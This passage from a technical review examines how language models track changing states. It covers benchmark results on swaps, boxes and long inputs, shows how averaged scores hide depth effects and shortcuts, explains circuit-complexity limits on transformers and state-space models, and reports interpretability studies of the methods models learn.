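Google DeepMind does not specify which average this is, but it is probably the percentage of all problems solved. The card gives Gemma 3 27B 19.3%, which is close to the 18.8% of all problems that Kazemi and colleagues reported for it and far from their harmonic mean of 4.9%. The right comparison for Gemma 4 is therefore probably o3-mini's 54.2%, not its harmonic mean of 44.8%. On that basis, a model small enough to run on a workstation beat the best result of early 2025 by 20 points about a year later.

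Part of Gemma 4's improvement over Gemma 3 comes from written reasoning, which Gemma 4 can do at length and Gemma 3 was not set up to do in this comparison. Memorization during pretraining probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Gemma 4's pretraining data ends in January 2025 and BBEH came out the following month. Later stages of training could still have included BBEH problems or similar ones.

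The card gives only the total score, which is not evidence that Gemma 4 can handle calendars or swaps. The two tasks make up 400 of the 4,520 problems, so a model that failed all 400 could still score 91%. There seem to be no published BBEH scores for the leading closed models of late 2026. Those models are stronger than Gemma 4 in general and would probably do better here too.

### Right once and right every time

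When models score nearly 100% on a benchmark, researchers can make the problems harder, or they can keep the problems easy and require a model to get them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It has 544 questions that most people can answer easily, some of them about pictures. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change details such as the wording or the objects.

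They tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every family of questions they were right at least once in four tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%.

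Much of the drop is expected when a model must give more right answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score therefore does not by itself mean the model's ability is unstable, but it is useful to someone who needs a model to book meetings without supervision, because it shows how quickly rare errors add up.

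Like BBEH, the exam depends on particular models' failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter is fairly mild, since a question that each model gets right 95% of the time would pass it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming independent errors. But the exam still overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

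The results provide little direct evidence about calendars or swaps, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Letting models reason for longer helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. The category closest to the swap task, following rules for manipulating symbols, has only eight families.

The method would be easy to apply to the older puzzles, but a model that answers consistently may still be using a shortcut. Crossing out options or applying only one person's swaps works equally well when the names and objects change, so the variations would also have to change the structure of the problem.

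## Tests that vary the number and kind of changes

A single accuracy figure can hide the depth at which a model starts to fail. Suppose a question has m possible answers, a model carries out each change correctly with probability p, and it ends up guessing after any mistake. At depth d, its expected accuracy is

a(d) = pᵈ + (1 − pᵈ)/m.

With three possible answers and p = 0.82, average accuracy over depths 1 to 10 is about 60%. A model that is perfect up to depth 4 and guesses from depth 5 onwards has the same average. Plotting accuracy against depth distinguishes the two, because the model with p = 0.82 already makes mistakes after one change.

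An average score is even more misleading when many of the questions involve no change. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) re-examined a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas about seven beakers of coloured liquid. After instructions such as pouring one beaker into another, a classifier predicted each beaker's contents from a language model's internal representations, and it was right about 75% of the time. But an instruction affects at most two beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the right answer was the starting contents. In another 24.9% the beaker had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. The classifier scored 86.8% on these easy cases and 3.1% on the rest.

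Recent models still have this problem. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate an environment, including its configuration. Seven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the configuration right 99% to 100% of the time when it stayed the same, but only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed. Their overall scores of 39% to 43.5% don't reflect their accuracy in either case.

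### The boxes task

To avoid these problems, Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task, which has seven boxes and up to 12 operations. Each operation puts objects into a box, takes them out or moves them to another box. Suppose Box 1 contains a key and Box 2 contains a cup and a map. Someone puts a coin into Box 1, moves the map from Box 2 to Box 1, and removes the key from Box 1. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains", and the right answer is the coin and the map.

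There are 2,200 such stories. The researchers can ask about every box at the start and after each operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per story. An answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. No operation simply empties a box, because a model could then ignore everything before it.

"Entity Tracking in Language Models" reports accuracy by the number of operations on a box, to set aside questions that a model can answer by copying the box's initial contents. It also separates out boxes that ended up with their initial contents, since copying works for those even after several operations. For example, if someone puts a coin into a box and takes it out again, two operations have affected the box, but its contents are the same as at the start.

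The original GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 consistently beat a baseline that picks random objects mentioned together with the box, and it was still right more than 25% of the time after seven operations. It did worse on stories with instructions that do not name the objects, such as "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5", and its accuracy on these fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew.

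Two results from *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* show why the separate scores matter:

| Model | All questions | No operation on the box | One or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 7B with extra arithmetic training | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |

These figures imply that nothing had happened to the box in about 26% of the questions, so perfect copying alone would earn that score. The first model scored higher overall, but the second did slightly better on the questions that required tracking. Neither beat the random baseline on those questions.

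Some shortcuts work at every depth, so separating the results by depth does not expose them. In the original boxes stories, no two objects have the same name, so a model can treat "Remove the pill from Box 0" as an instruction to leave pills out of every box and never be wrong. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* introduced stories in which this shortcut fails. In one kind, Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a jar and another pill. After the removal from Box 0, Code Llama 13B also left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of stories, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 27%. In another kind, an object is removed from one box and then put into a different one. Code Llama 13B wrongly left the object out 62% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 1% of the time.

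In a third kind, the model is asked to remove a hat from one box when the hat is in another. Error rates were high here too, at 84% and 49%, but they are weaker evidence because a person might also assume that the writer had named the wrong box and wanted the hat removed.

### Training on code

In Kim and Schuster's experiment, all three GPT-3.5 models did better than all three versions of GPT-3. The GPT-3.5 models were trained on a large amount of code, and one of them was not trained on human feedback, so code seemed a more likely cause than human feedback. Following a program requires tracking its variables, which could help a model learn to track boxes.

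OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so the 2024 study compared open models with versions further trained on code. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B did consistently better on questions about boxes that at least one operation had affected. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B gained little. The best model, a 70B version of Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of these questions right. Further training on mathematics made little difference. For example, it raised Code Llama 34B's score from 45.5% to 47.9%.

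Code Llama was trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and DeepSeek-Coder on two trillion more than its base model. The study included no model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text, so some of the benefit could come from more training of any kind. This question is now largely historical because developers routinely include code in the training data of general models.

### People in a line, objects in hands and lights in rooms

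Rezaee and colleagues, whose extension of the shuffled-objects task appeared earlier, built three tasks in which depth varies from 0 to 10:

| Task | Starting state | Each change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearWorld | Three people stand in a line | Two people swap positions | Is one person to the left or right of another? |
| HandSwap | Three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing | Two people swap what they hold | What is one person holding? |
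| Lights | The lights in three rooms are on or off | Someone presses one of five switches | Is the light in one room on or off? |

Each experiment used 50 stories with ten changes, and the model answered a question at every depth. For comparison, a "stateless" baseline answers from the starting state and ignores all the changes. These are some of the LinearWorld results for models that were not told to write out their reasoning:

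| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% | 48% | 39% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stateless baseline | 100% | 48% | 58% | 42% | 53% | 52% |

GPT-3.5 clearly understood the starting positions and the question, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing after a single swap. Llama 3 8B scored about the same from depth 1 onwards. However, it answered only 46% of questions about the starting positions correctly at depth 0, so its other scores can't be used to judge its tracking. GPT-4o stayed at 90% or above at every depth.

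GPT-4o probably did better partly because it wrote out its reasoning without being told to. The correlation between depth and its response length was 0.85 without an instruction to write out its reasoning and 0.91 with one. For GPT-3.5, both correlations were close to zero. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 85% at depth 1 but only 56% at depth 2.

The stateless baseline goes up and down in LinearWorld for a reason that has nothing to do with difficulty. As in the three-person shuffled-objects task, an odd number of swaps always has the same result as one swap. If that swap involves two neighbours, it reverses the order of one of the three pairs of people. If it involves the two people at the ends, it reverses all three. When every swap is equally likely, the chance that the pair in the question has changed its order is therefore

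(1 + 1 + 3)/9 = 5/9,

and the baseline is right 4/9 of the time, or 44%. After two or more swaps, if the number is even, the same reasoning gives 5/9, or 56%. The reported baseline averages exactly these values. A model that ignored every swap would thus appear to improve by 12 points whenever the depth went from odd to even, so researchers should compare each score with the baseline at the same depth.

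Rezaee and colleagues also ran a version that asks only about pairs whose order has changed, so a model that ignores the swaps scores 0%. With five people in the line, Llama 3 70B scored 72% at depth 1 on ordinary questions and 50% on these. This version has its own shortcut, since reversing the starting order always gives the right answer. The models were given only one solved example and were unlikely to pick up the shortcut, but a model trained on many such questions could learn it.

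### Ten changes of different kinds

Depth does not mean the same thing in all three tasks. In the Lights prompt that Rezaee and colleagues print, a switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, and each room responds to four of the five switches. The last press alone therefore determines the answer 80% of the time. At depth 3, Llama 3 70B scored 92% on Lights without instructions to write out steps, compared with 38% on HandSwap and 34% on LinearWorld.

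They also replaced the swaps in LinearWorld with moves, such as "Person A moves 5 units to the left". The questions still concerned pairs whose order had changed. At depth 3, GPT-3.5 scored 90% with moves and 48% with swaps, and Llama 3 70B scored 96% and 50%. Although moves require arithmetic, a solver can add up each person's moves separately and in any order, and the models often did this in their written solutions. Swaps can't be handled this way because their order matters.

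### Stories, small models and people

The boxes stories read more like programs than ordinary prose, and nobody had formally tested people on them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories about someone tidying a room. The stories have five levels of difficulty, from one object put in one place to four objects and four places. The question is always where a particular object ended up.

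The researchers tested 48 native English speakers on the first four levels. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one version they named the place themselves, and in the other they chose between two answers.

| People's accuracy | Simplest level | Fourth level | All four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choosing an answer | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

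These figures leave out people who scored below 50% on a task, seven in the first version and five in the second, so the average for everyone would be lower. Even at the simplest level, more than a tenth of the answers were wrong, probably because people read hurriedly. Kim and Schuster argue that a fair comparison with a language model would let people reread the text, because the model has access to all of it. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with the boxes stories when they could reread them. The 75% measures what people remember after one quick reading, and they could probably work out much more with the story in front of them.

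Models were given two continuations of the story and counted as correct if they assigned the higher probability to the one in which the object is taken from the right place. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level. Replacing the objects with invented words, or with unlikely ones such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models were not relying on where such objects are usually found.

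This looks very different from the boxes results, where GPT-3 failed despite having 175 billion parameters. The smallest open models that did well there had 7 or 13 billion parameters and extensive training on code. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that these requirements reflect the program-like form of the boxes task rather than a limit on tracking.

### Wording, answer format or tracking

The two tests differ in more than their wording. For example, the stories involve few moves per object. In the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, no object moves more than twice, and at the two hardest levels each one moves only once. Higher levels add objects and places but do not lengthen the chain of changes.

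A model can also solve all 11 printed stories that ask for the place directly by finding the last sentence that names the object and answering with the last place in that sentence. The stories come from templates, so this rule probably works on the others too. The rule is sensible, since putting a key in a drawer determines where the key is, wherever it was before, but it lets a model answer without combining two changes.

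The boxes question usually requires a model to combine the operations with the opening description, even when there is only one operation. After "Put the coin into Box 1", for example, the model still has to know what was already in Box 1 to list its contents. Kim and Schuster deliberately left out operations that would make the earlier text irrelevant, whereas in the stories, every move makes the earlier text irrelevant for the object that moves.

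The answer format also affects scores. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained to follow instructions scored 78.0% when choosing between continuations but 55.3% when naming the place. Guessing gets about 50% on the first and, with four possible places, about 25% on the second, so the real difference is smaller than it looks. Pythia models did no better than guessing when naming the place, so the finding about 410 million parameters applies only to choosing between continuations. Some of those choices may be easy, because in three of the five pairs printed in full, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. A model could assign that continuation a lower probability without having tracked the object.

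There is good evidence that wording alone can make a large difference to accuracy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which presents the same sequence of changes in six forms, including program code, spreadsheet cells and the painting of cubes. On the easiest kind of sequence, small models were almost perfect with one form but close to guessing with the spreadsheet. Kim and Schuster found a similar effect when they fine-tuned a small T5 model on boxes stories. It became almost perfect on new stories, but did much worse when they used different words from the training stories.

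That T5 result also shows that a small model can learn the boxes task, so size alone does not explain why much larger models failed at it. The results most likely disagree because the tasks ask different questions. Finding an object requires knowing its last move, while listing a box's contents requires tracking everything that happened to the box. Differences in wording and answer format probably also contribute.

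To check this, researchers could ask "Where is the coin?" about the boxes stories and "What is in the drawer?" about the tidying stories, using the same answer format for both. If small models could answer the first question but not the second in either kind of story, the wording would not be the main cause. The stories also don't settle whether the finding about code holds, because Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained partly on code.

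### Thousands of changes

By 2026, ten changes were too few to challenge leading models. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests three kinds of problem, including tracking positions in space, at lengths from 5 to 50 steps. Telling models to write out the full state did not help them handle more steps. Measuring accuracy at each length by final answers alone may slightly overstate models' ability, since 14.5% of the right answers followed a mistake in the written steps.

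StateBench goes much further, with between 8 and 64,000 assignments of values to variables. It also varies the kind of change while keeping the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same. For example, suppose x starts at 4 and y at 2:

| Kind of change | Example | Final values | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Set x to 4 and y to 2 again | 4, 2 | Any assignment to x |
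| Overwriting | Set x to 2 and y to 4 | 2, 4 | The last assignment to x |
| Increment | Subtract 2 from x and add 2 to y | 2, 4 | The starting value and every change to x |
| Swap | Exchange x and y | 2, 4 | The order of the swaps and the values of other variables |

A mistake about a variable's value disappears when a later assignment overwrites the variable, but stays in the result when the later changes are increments or swaps. The tidying stories mostly resemble the second row, and the shuffled-objects task resembles the fourth.

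Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An average over all four kinds would have hidden this difference, just as the average over the beakers did. The result for increments also adds to the LinearWorld result for moves. Changes that can be added up in any order make a short problem easier, but they do not keep models accurate over a very long list.

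*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models on even longer inputs. In one task, people swap cups that hide balls, and the model has to say where the balls are. In another, it has to keep track of piles of coins as people add, remove and swap coins. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were often no better than naive baselines on these tasks, although they were nearly perfect at finding facts in texts of that length. The models used medium reasoning effort, and the prompt told them not to rely on code, so the results do not show how well they would do if they could run programs.

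Many of the failures come from how models use their output tokens. One Qwen model listed the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens around swap 817. If each swap takes about 12 tokens to describe, an input of 128,000 tokens contains more than 10,000 swaps. The 16,000 extra tokens that the researchers allowed for reasoning would then provide about 1.5 tokens per swap. Allowing 32,000 would provide only about three, which may explain why it brought little improvement.

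The puzzle may have had a shorter solution, because the question asked about only three balls while the swaps took place on many tables. If the balls stay on their own tables, a solver can skip every swap on the other tables. This would take some planning before the first step, but no better memory for swaps.

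## How transformers compute a changing state

Most language models, including the GPT, Llama and Gemma families, are transformers. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a new list of numbers for every token, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

Developers fix the number of layers when they build a model, but a story can contain any number of swaps. A person can follow a long story by updating a mental picture after each sentence, while a model that has to answer at once must make all its updates within its layers. If each layer could carry out only the next swap, a model with 30 layers could follow at most 30 swaps.

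### Combining changes in pairs

A model can get further than that, because it doesn't have to start at the beginning of the story. Suppose Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Claire and Dave, and finally Alice and Bob again. The effect of the last two swaps can be worked out without knowing who had what before them:

| Swaps | Alice gets | Bob gets | Claire gets | Dave gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
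| First two | Bob's | Claire's | Alice's | Dave's |
| Last two | Bob's | Alice's | Dave's | Claire's |
| All four | Claire's | Bob's | Dave's | Alice's |

The third row follows from the other two. In the last two swaps, Alice gets whatever Bob has at that point, and the first two swaps gave Bob Claire's object, so Alice ends up with Claire's. This works because composing permutations is associative, which means that the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same:

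τ₁ ∘ τ₂ ∘ τ₃ ∘ τ₄ = (τ₁ ∘ τ₂) ∘ (τ₃ ∘ τ₄).

A model can combine every neighbouring pair of changes in a story at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number left to combine, so n changes take log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten, and 64,000 take 16.

In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on the number of layers a transformer needs to track changes. If the answer depends on a chain of d changes, each acting on the result of the one before, the transformer needs at least log₂(d + 1) layers, rounded up. With L layers, it can therefore follow a chain of at most 2ᴸ − 1 changes.

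They tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. In one task, the model read 16 blocks of eight numbers. Each number after the first block gave the position of a number in the previous block, and the model had to follow these references back to the first block, through up to 15 links. The other task was a harder version of the boxes task, with up to 31 operations. It always used instructions such as "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", which don't name the objects, and the model had to list the contents of every box.

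| Layers | Longest chain allowed | References followed correctly | All boxes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.9% | not tested |
| 2 | 3 | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 15 | 98.5% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 100% | 97.0% |

The results fit the theorem well. Four layers should be just enough for 15 links, and the four-layer models came close to a perfect score, although only the five-layer models reached it every time.

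The proof assumes that a layer can connect two states only if one directly produces the other, which rules out some legitimate solutions. If someone flips a light switch 1,000 times, each state depends on the one before, so the formula gives ten layers. But a model could count the flips and check whether the number is odd, as in the coin problem that Wei and colleagues used. The theorem applies only when no such shortcut exists.

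### Why five items are different

Some state-tracking problems probably cannot be solved without working through the chain step by step. Mathematicians study them as word problems, where the "word" is a sequence of permutations and the task is to find the single permutation that has the same effect as the whole sequence. A method solves the word problem only if it works for sequences of every length.

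With three items, counting is enough to track their order. Suppose the objects a, b and c lie in a row. R moves each object one place to the right, with the last one going to the front, and F swaps the last two. These two moves can produce every rearrangement. An R that comes after an odd number of Fs has the same effect as a move to the left, so it counts as −1 instead of +1.

In the sequence R, F, R, R, F, the first R counts as +1. The other two Rs come after one F, so they count as −1 each, and the total is −1. The number of Fs is even, so they cancel, and the result should be one move to the left, from abc to bca. Carrying out the five moves one at a time gives cab, cba, acb, bac and then the same result, bca. None of the counts depends on the result of an earlier move, so a model could make them all at once, however long the sequence is.

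The word problem for four items can also be broken down into a fixed number of counting problems, though with more stages. The problem for five items cannot be broken down this way, because the permutations of a set of items form a solvable group only when there are four items or fewer.

Computer scientists describe the difference in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and it corresponds roughly to the number of layers in a transformer.

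- TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, whatever the length of the input. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but only at a moderate rate, and their gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are on.
- NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Each gate takes only two inputs.

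Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The word problem for three or four items is in TC0. The word problem for five items is in NC1, because a circuit can combine the permutations in pairs. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that it is among the hardest problems in NC1, since every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If the fixed-depth circuits of TC0 could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

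In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) use this to describe the limits of language models. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass is in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer questions about swaps among five people for stories of every length.

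The condition matters because, when Merrill and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that the two classes differ, although most researchers believe they do. AI has since settled several old questions in complexity theory. However, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results from an OpenAI model as of 7 October 2026, has no heading for this question among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

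### What the limit explains about test scores

The limit concerns stories of unlimited length, so it explains very little about BIG-bench items, which have three, five or seven swaps. A 30-layer model that used one layer for each round of pairing could combine more than a billion swaps. In tests by Rezaee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 dropped to chance after one or two swaps. That is far too few to reach the limit, so the model must have failed for some other reason, most likely because it had never learned a good method.

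The wording of a task can also decide whether the limit applies. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, and "Alice and Carl trade coins". Stories of this form are as hard as the five-item word problem, and so are the five- and seven-person swap stories if they can go on indefinitely. But Merrill and colleagues note that the boxes task isn't that hard in the format Kim and Schuster use as their main example, probably because its instructions name the objects. After "Move the map from Box 2 to Box 1", a reader knows where the map is, whatever happened to it before, but can't tell from "Alice and Carl trade coins" alone which coin Alice gets.

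Merrill and colleagues prove that working out the final position in a chess game from a list of moves is as hard as the five-item problem if each move gives only the starting and ending squares, such as "a8 to a7". Standard notation also gives the type of piece, which may make the task easier.

They also trained small models from scratch to multiply sequences of permutations, and looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each sequence length. They used three sets of 60 operations. The first was the 60 permutations of five items that take an even number of swaps, which are as hard to combine as all 120 permutations. Order also matters in the second set, but combining its operations is a problem in TC0. The third was addition on a clock with 60 hours, where order doesn't matter.

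On the first set, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers on the second set, for which a fixed-depth circuit exists. Either transformers can't express that solution, or they can but don't learn it in training. So if a model needs more layers for longer stories, the difference between TC0 and NC1 isn't necessarily the reason.

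### Why many state-space models share the limit

Recurrent networks, such as the ESIM model tested on HANS, don't have this problem. They update a state after each token, so a longer text gets more steps of computation. In the same experiments, a recurrent network with one layer learned all three sets at every length tested. But a recurrent network's steps have to happen one after another, which makes training on long texts slow.

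State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, were meant to combine the advantages of both designs. At token i, they update a state h using the input x:

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ.

This update only multiplies and adds, so the whole calculation can be written out in advance. An early token contributes to the final state its input multiplied by B and then by all the later matrices A. What the model can track therefore depends on how hard it is to multiply those matrices together. Many researchers expected these models, which look like recurrent networks, to be better at tracking than transformers.

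In S4, every A is the same matrix, so the product depends only on how many tokens there are. In Mamba, A can change from token to token, but it is diagonal, which means that all its entries off the main diagonal are zero. Multiplying diagonal matrices just multiplies the entries in each position, and the order makes no difference:

diag(2, 3) × diag(5, 7) = diag(5, 7) × diag(2, 3) = diag(10, 21).

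The order of swaps matters. Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC0, like transformers and under the same assumption about precision. So unless TC0 equals NC1, they can't solve the five-item word problem either. In the experiments, both needed more layers for longer sequences of permutations. Transformers needed at least as many layers, and often more.

### Why written steps lift the limit

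All of these limits apply to a model that answers immediately. When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. If it writes down what everyone has after each swap, it only needs to read the previous line and apply one swap to write the next. This takes the same small number of layers for the 500th swap as for the first.

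Rezaee and colleagues describe the intermediate text a transformer writes as a form of memory. A recurrent network can keep changing its internal state, but a transformer can store a result for later steps only in the text it is writing. The researchers cite theoretical work from 2024 suggesting that transformers can solve inherently sequential problems if they can write as many intermediate tokens as they need.

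The number of written steps has to grow with the length of the story. A model that always writes ten tokens before it answers gets only ten more passes, so its amount of sequential computation is still fixed. Output limits therefore matter a lot for very long stories, such as the one in which a Qwen model ran out of tokens around swap 817. The steps also have to contain useful information. The theory doesn't settle whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes.

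### Two methods that small models learn

The theory describes what a transformer could compute but not what it learns to do. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small models on the word problem for three and five items and examined how they solved it. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on text and others starting from random weights. Most experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The training data came from a million sequences of 100 permutations, and the model had to give the arrangement after each permutation.

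Li and colleagues considered four methods. A model could apply one permutation per layer, solve the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers, combine permutations in pairs (the associative method), or first find the parity of the result and then work out the rest by pairing (the parity-associative method).

The parity of a permutation is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. To find the parity of a long sequence of permutations, it is enough to count the odd ones. In this example, Alice, Bob and Claire start with objects a, b and c. In one of the changes, Alice gets Claire's object, Bob gets Alice's and Claire gets Bob's. This takes two swaps, so the permutation is even.

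| Change | Parity of the change | Parity so far | Alice, Bob, Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | even | a, b, c |
| Alice and Bob swap | odd | odd | b, a, c |
| Everybody passes their object along | even | odd | c, b, a |
| Bob and Claire swap | odd | even | c, a, b |
| Alice and Claire swap | odd | odd | b, a, c |

Three of the four changes are odd, so the result is odd. That leaves three of the six possible arrangements: (a, c, b), (c, b, a) and (b, a, c). Parity always rules out half the arrangements correctly, but it doesn't determine which of the rest is the answer. With five items, it narrows 120 arrangements to 60.

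Parity alone doesn't help a model identify one person's object, because Alice has a different object in each of the three arrangements above. But if Alice has b, parity determines what Bob and Claire have. In a game with five people, parity determines the last two objects once the other three are known. Parity therefore helps on a test that asks for the whole arrangement.

To find out which method a model used, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the arrangement or its parity from the model's internal numbers at each layer. The number of positions for which the probe could read the right arrangement roughly doubled from layer to layer, as expected if the model combined permutations in pairs. If the model had applied one permutation per layer, that number should have grown by about the same amount at each layer.

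A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers. They replaced the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the model's answer, and then restored the original numbers for the beginning of the sequence at one layer. If the original answer came back, that part of the sequence still carried information the model needed at that layer. The length they had to restore also grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth.

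The results for most models were consistent with one of the two pairing methods, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model went through the changes one by one. In the models that used parity, the probe could detect parity in early layers, long before it could detect the full arrangement. Some of these models' attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, attended mainly to the odd permutations, as a model would need to do to count them. With three items, the internal numbers for the six arrangements formed the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated odd arrangements from even ones, and the position on the triangle identified which of three pairs an arrangement belonged to.

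The method a model learned depended partly on chance and partly on the type of model. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods, much as identical BERT models did on HANS. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had been trained on text beforehand and the parity method if they had not. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity method.

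All the models failed beyond a certain sequence length, usually close to the length of their training sequences, but those that used the associative method tended to stay accurate on longer sequences than the parity models. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong, so the weak part of their method was the rest of the calculation. A test with sequences of only one length would not reveal this difference, because both kinds of model could score close to 100%.

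Li and colleagues say their evidence rules out some methods but doesn't prove that the models use exactly the procedures they describe. They also leave open whether models use either method for stories in ordinary language. Their models learned from many examples of one task, in which each permutation was a single symbol.

### What pretrained models do with the boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines how general models solve the boxes task without training on it. The models, Gemma 2 2B, Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, answered without writing out intermediate steps.

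The researchers first tested whether a model keeps a record of all the boxes as it reads. For each of the 100 objects, they trained a probe to predict which box the object was in, using the model's internal numbers at the last word before the answer. For objects mentioned in the story, these probes were right less than 30% of the time in Code Llama, compared with about 12% for guessing. A second set of probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question. They were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

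So the model had the contents of the box in the question ready, but not those of the others. It might still have tracked every box while reading and then kept only what the question required. The researchers therefore also probed the sentences describing each operation, and couldn't read the updated contents of the affected box there either. Their probes detect only information that a linear formula can extract, so they could have missed a record in a more complicated form.

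The model could still have worked through the operations one by one in its layers after reading the question. In that case, the probes should have found the box's contents after the first operation in earlier layers than its contents after the last. Instead, they found information about earlier and later states at about the same layers, which suggests that the model gathers everything relevant to the box in parallel.

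The researchers then looked at how Code Llama handles each kind of operation. After "Put the watch into Box 1", it finds the watch much as it finds an object from the opening description. Some attention heads connect each object to its box number, and later heads use the number in the question to look up the objects and copy their names. For the first step, the model mostly uses different heads for the two kinds of sentence, but these heads do a similar job.

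Removing an object works differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar as removed, which makes the model less likely to name it later. The probes could read this mark at both the word "jar" and the box number. To see which one the model used, the researchers erased the information that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. The model named the jar again when they erased it at the word "jar" in early layers, but not when they erased it at the box number.

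The mark that matters is therefore attached to the object and not to a particular box. This explains the failures described earlier, in which models left a pill out of Box 3 because someone had removed another pill from Box 0. The researchers predicted these failures from the internal evidence before they wrote the stories to test for them. They then erased the mark in the stories where the model had gone wrong:

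| Why the removal should not affect the answer | Code Llama 13B: fixed | Llama 3.1 70B: fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The object was not in the box named | 66% | 59% |
| Another box has an object with the same name | 73% | 74% |
| Someone later put the object into the box in question | 24% | 50% |

These figures are for the layer where erasing worked best, so they somewhat overstate its effect. The 50% is based on only a handful of cases, because Llama made this mistake in about 1% of 300 stories. Even so, the first two rows are good evidence that the mark causes many of the errors. The third kind of story requires more than a mark, because the model has to recognise that the object came back after it was removed, and a mark doesn't record the order of events.

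The researchers conclude that these models do not update states step by step, either as they read or from layer to layer. The small trained models, by contrast, appeared to combine changes over successive layers. The researchers suspect the difference comes from the boxes stories, which name the objects that each operation affects, so a model can often answer by looking up the relevant sentences. This fits Merrill and colleagues' observation that the format doesn't require the hardest kind of tracking.

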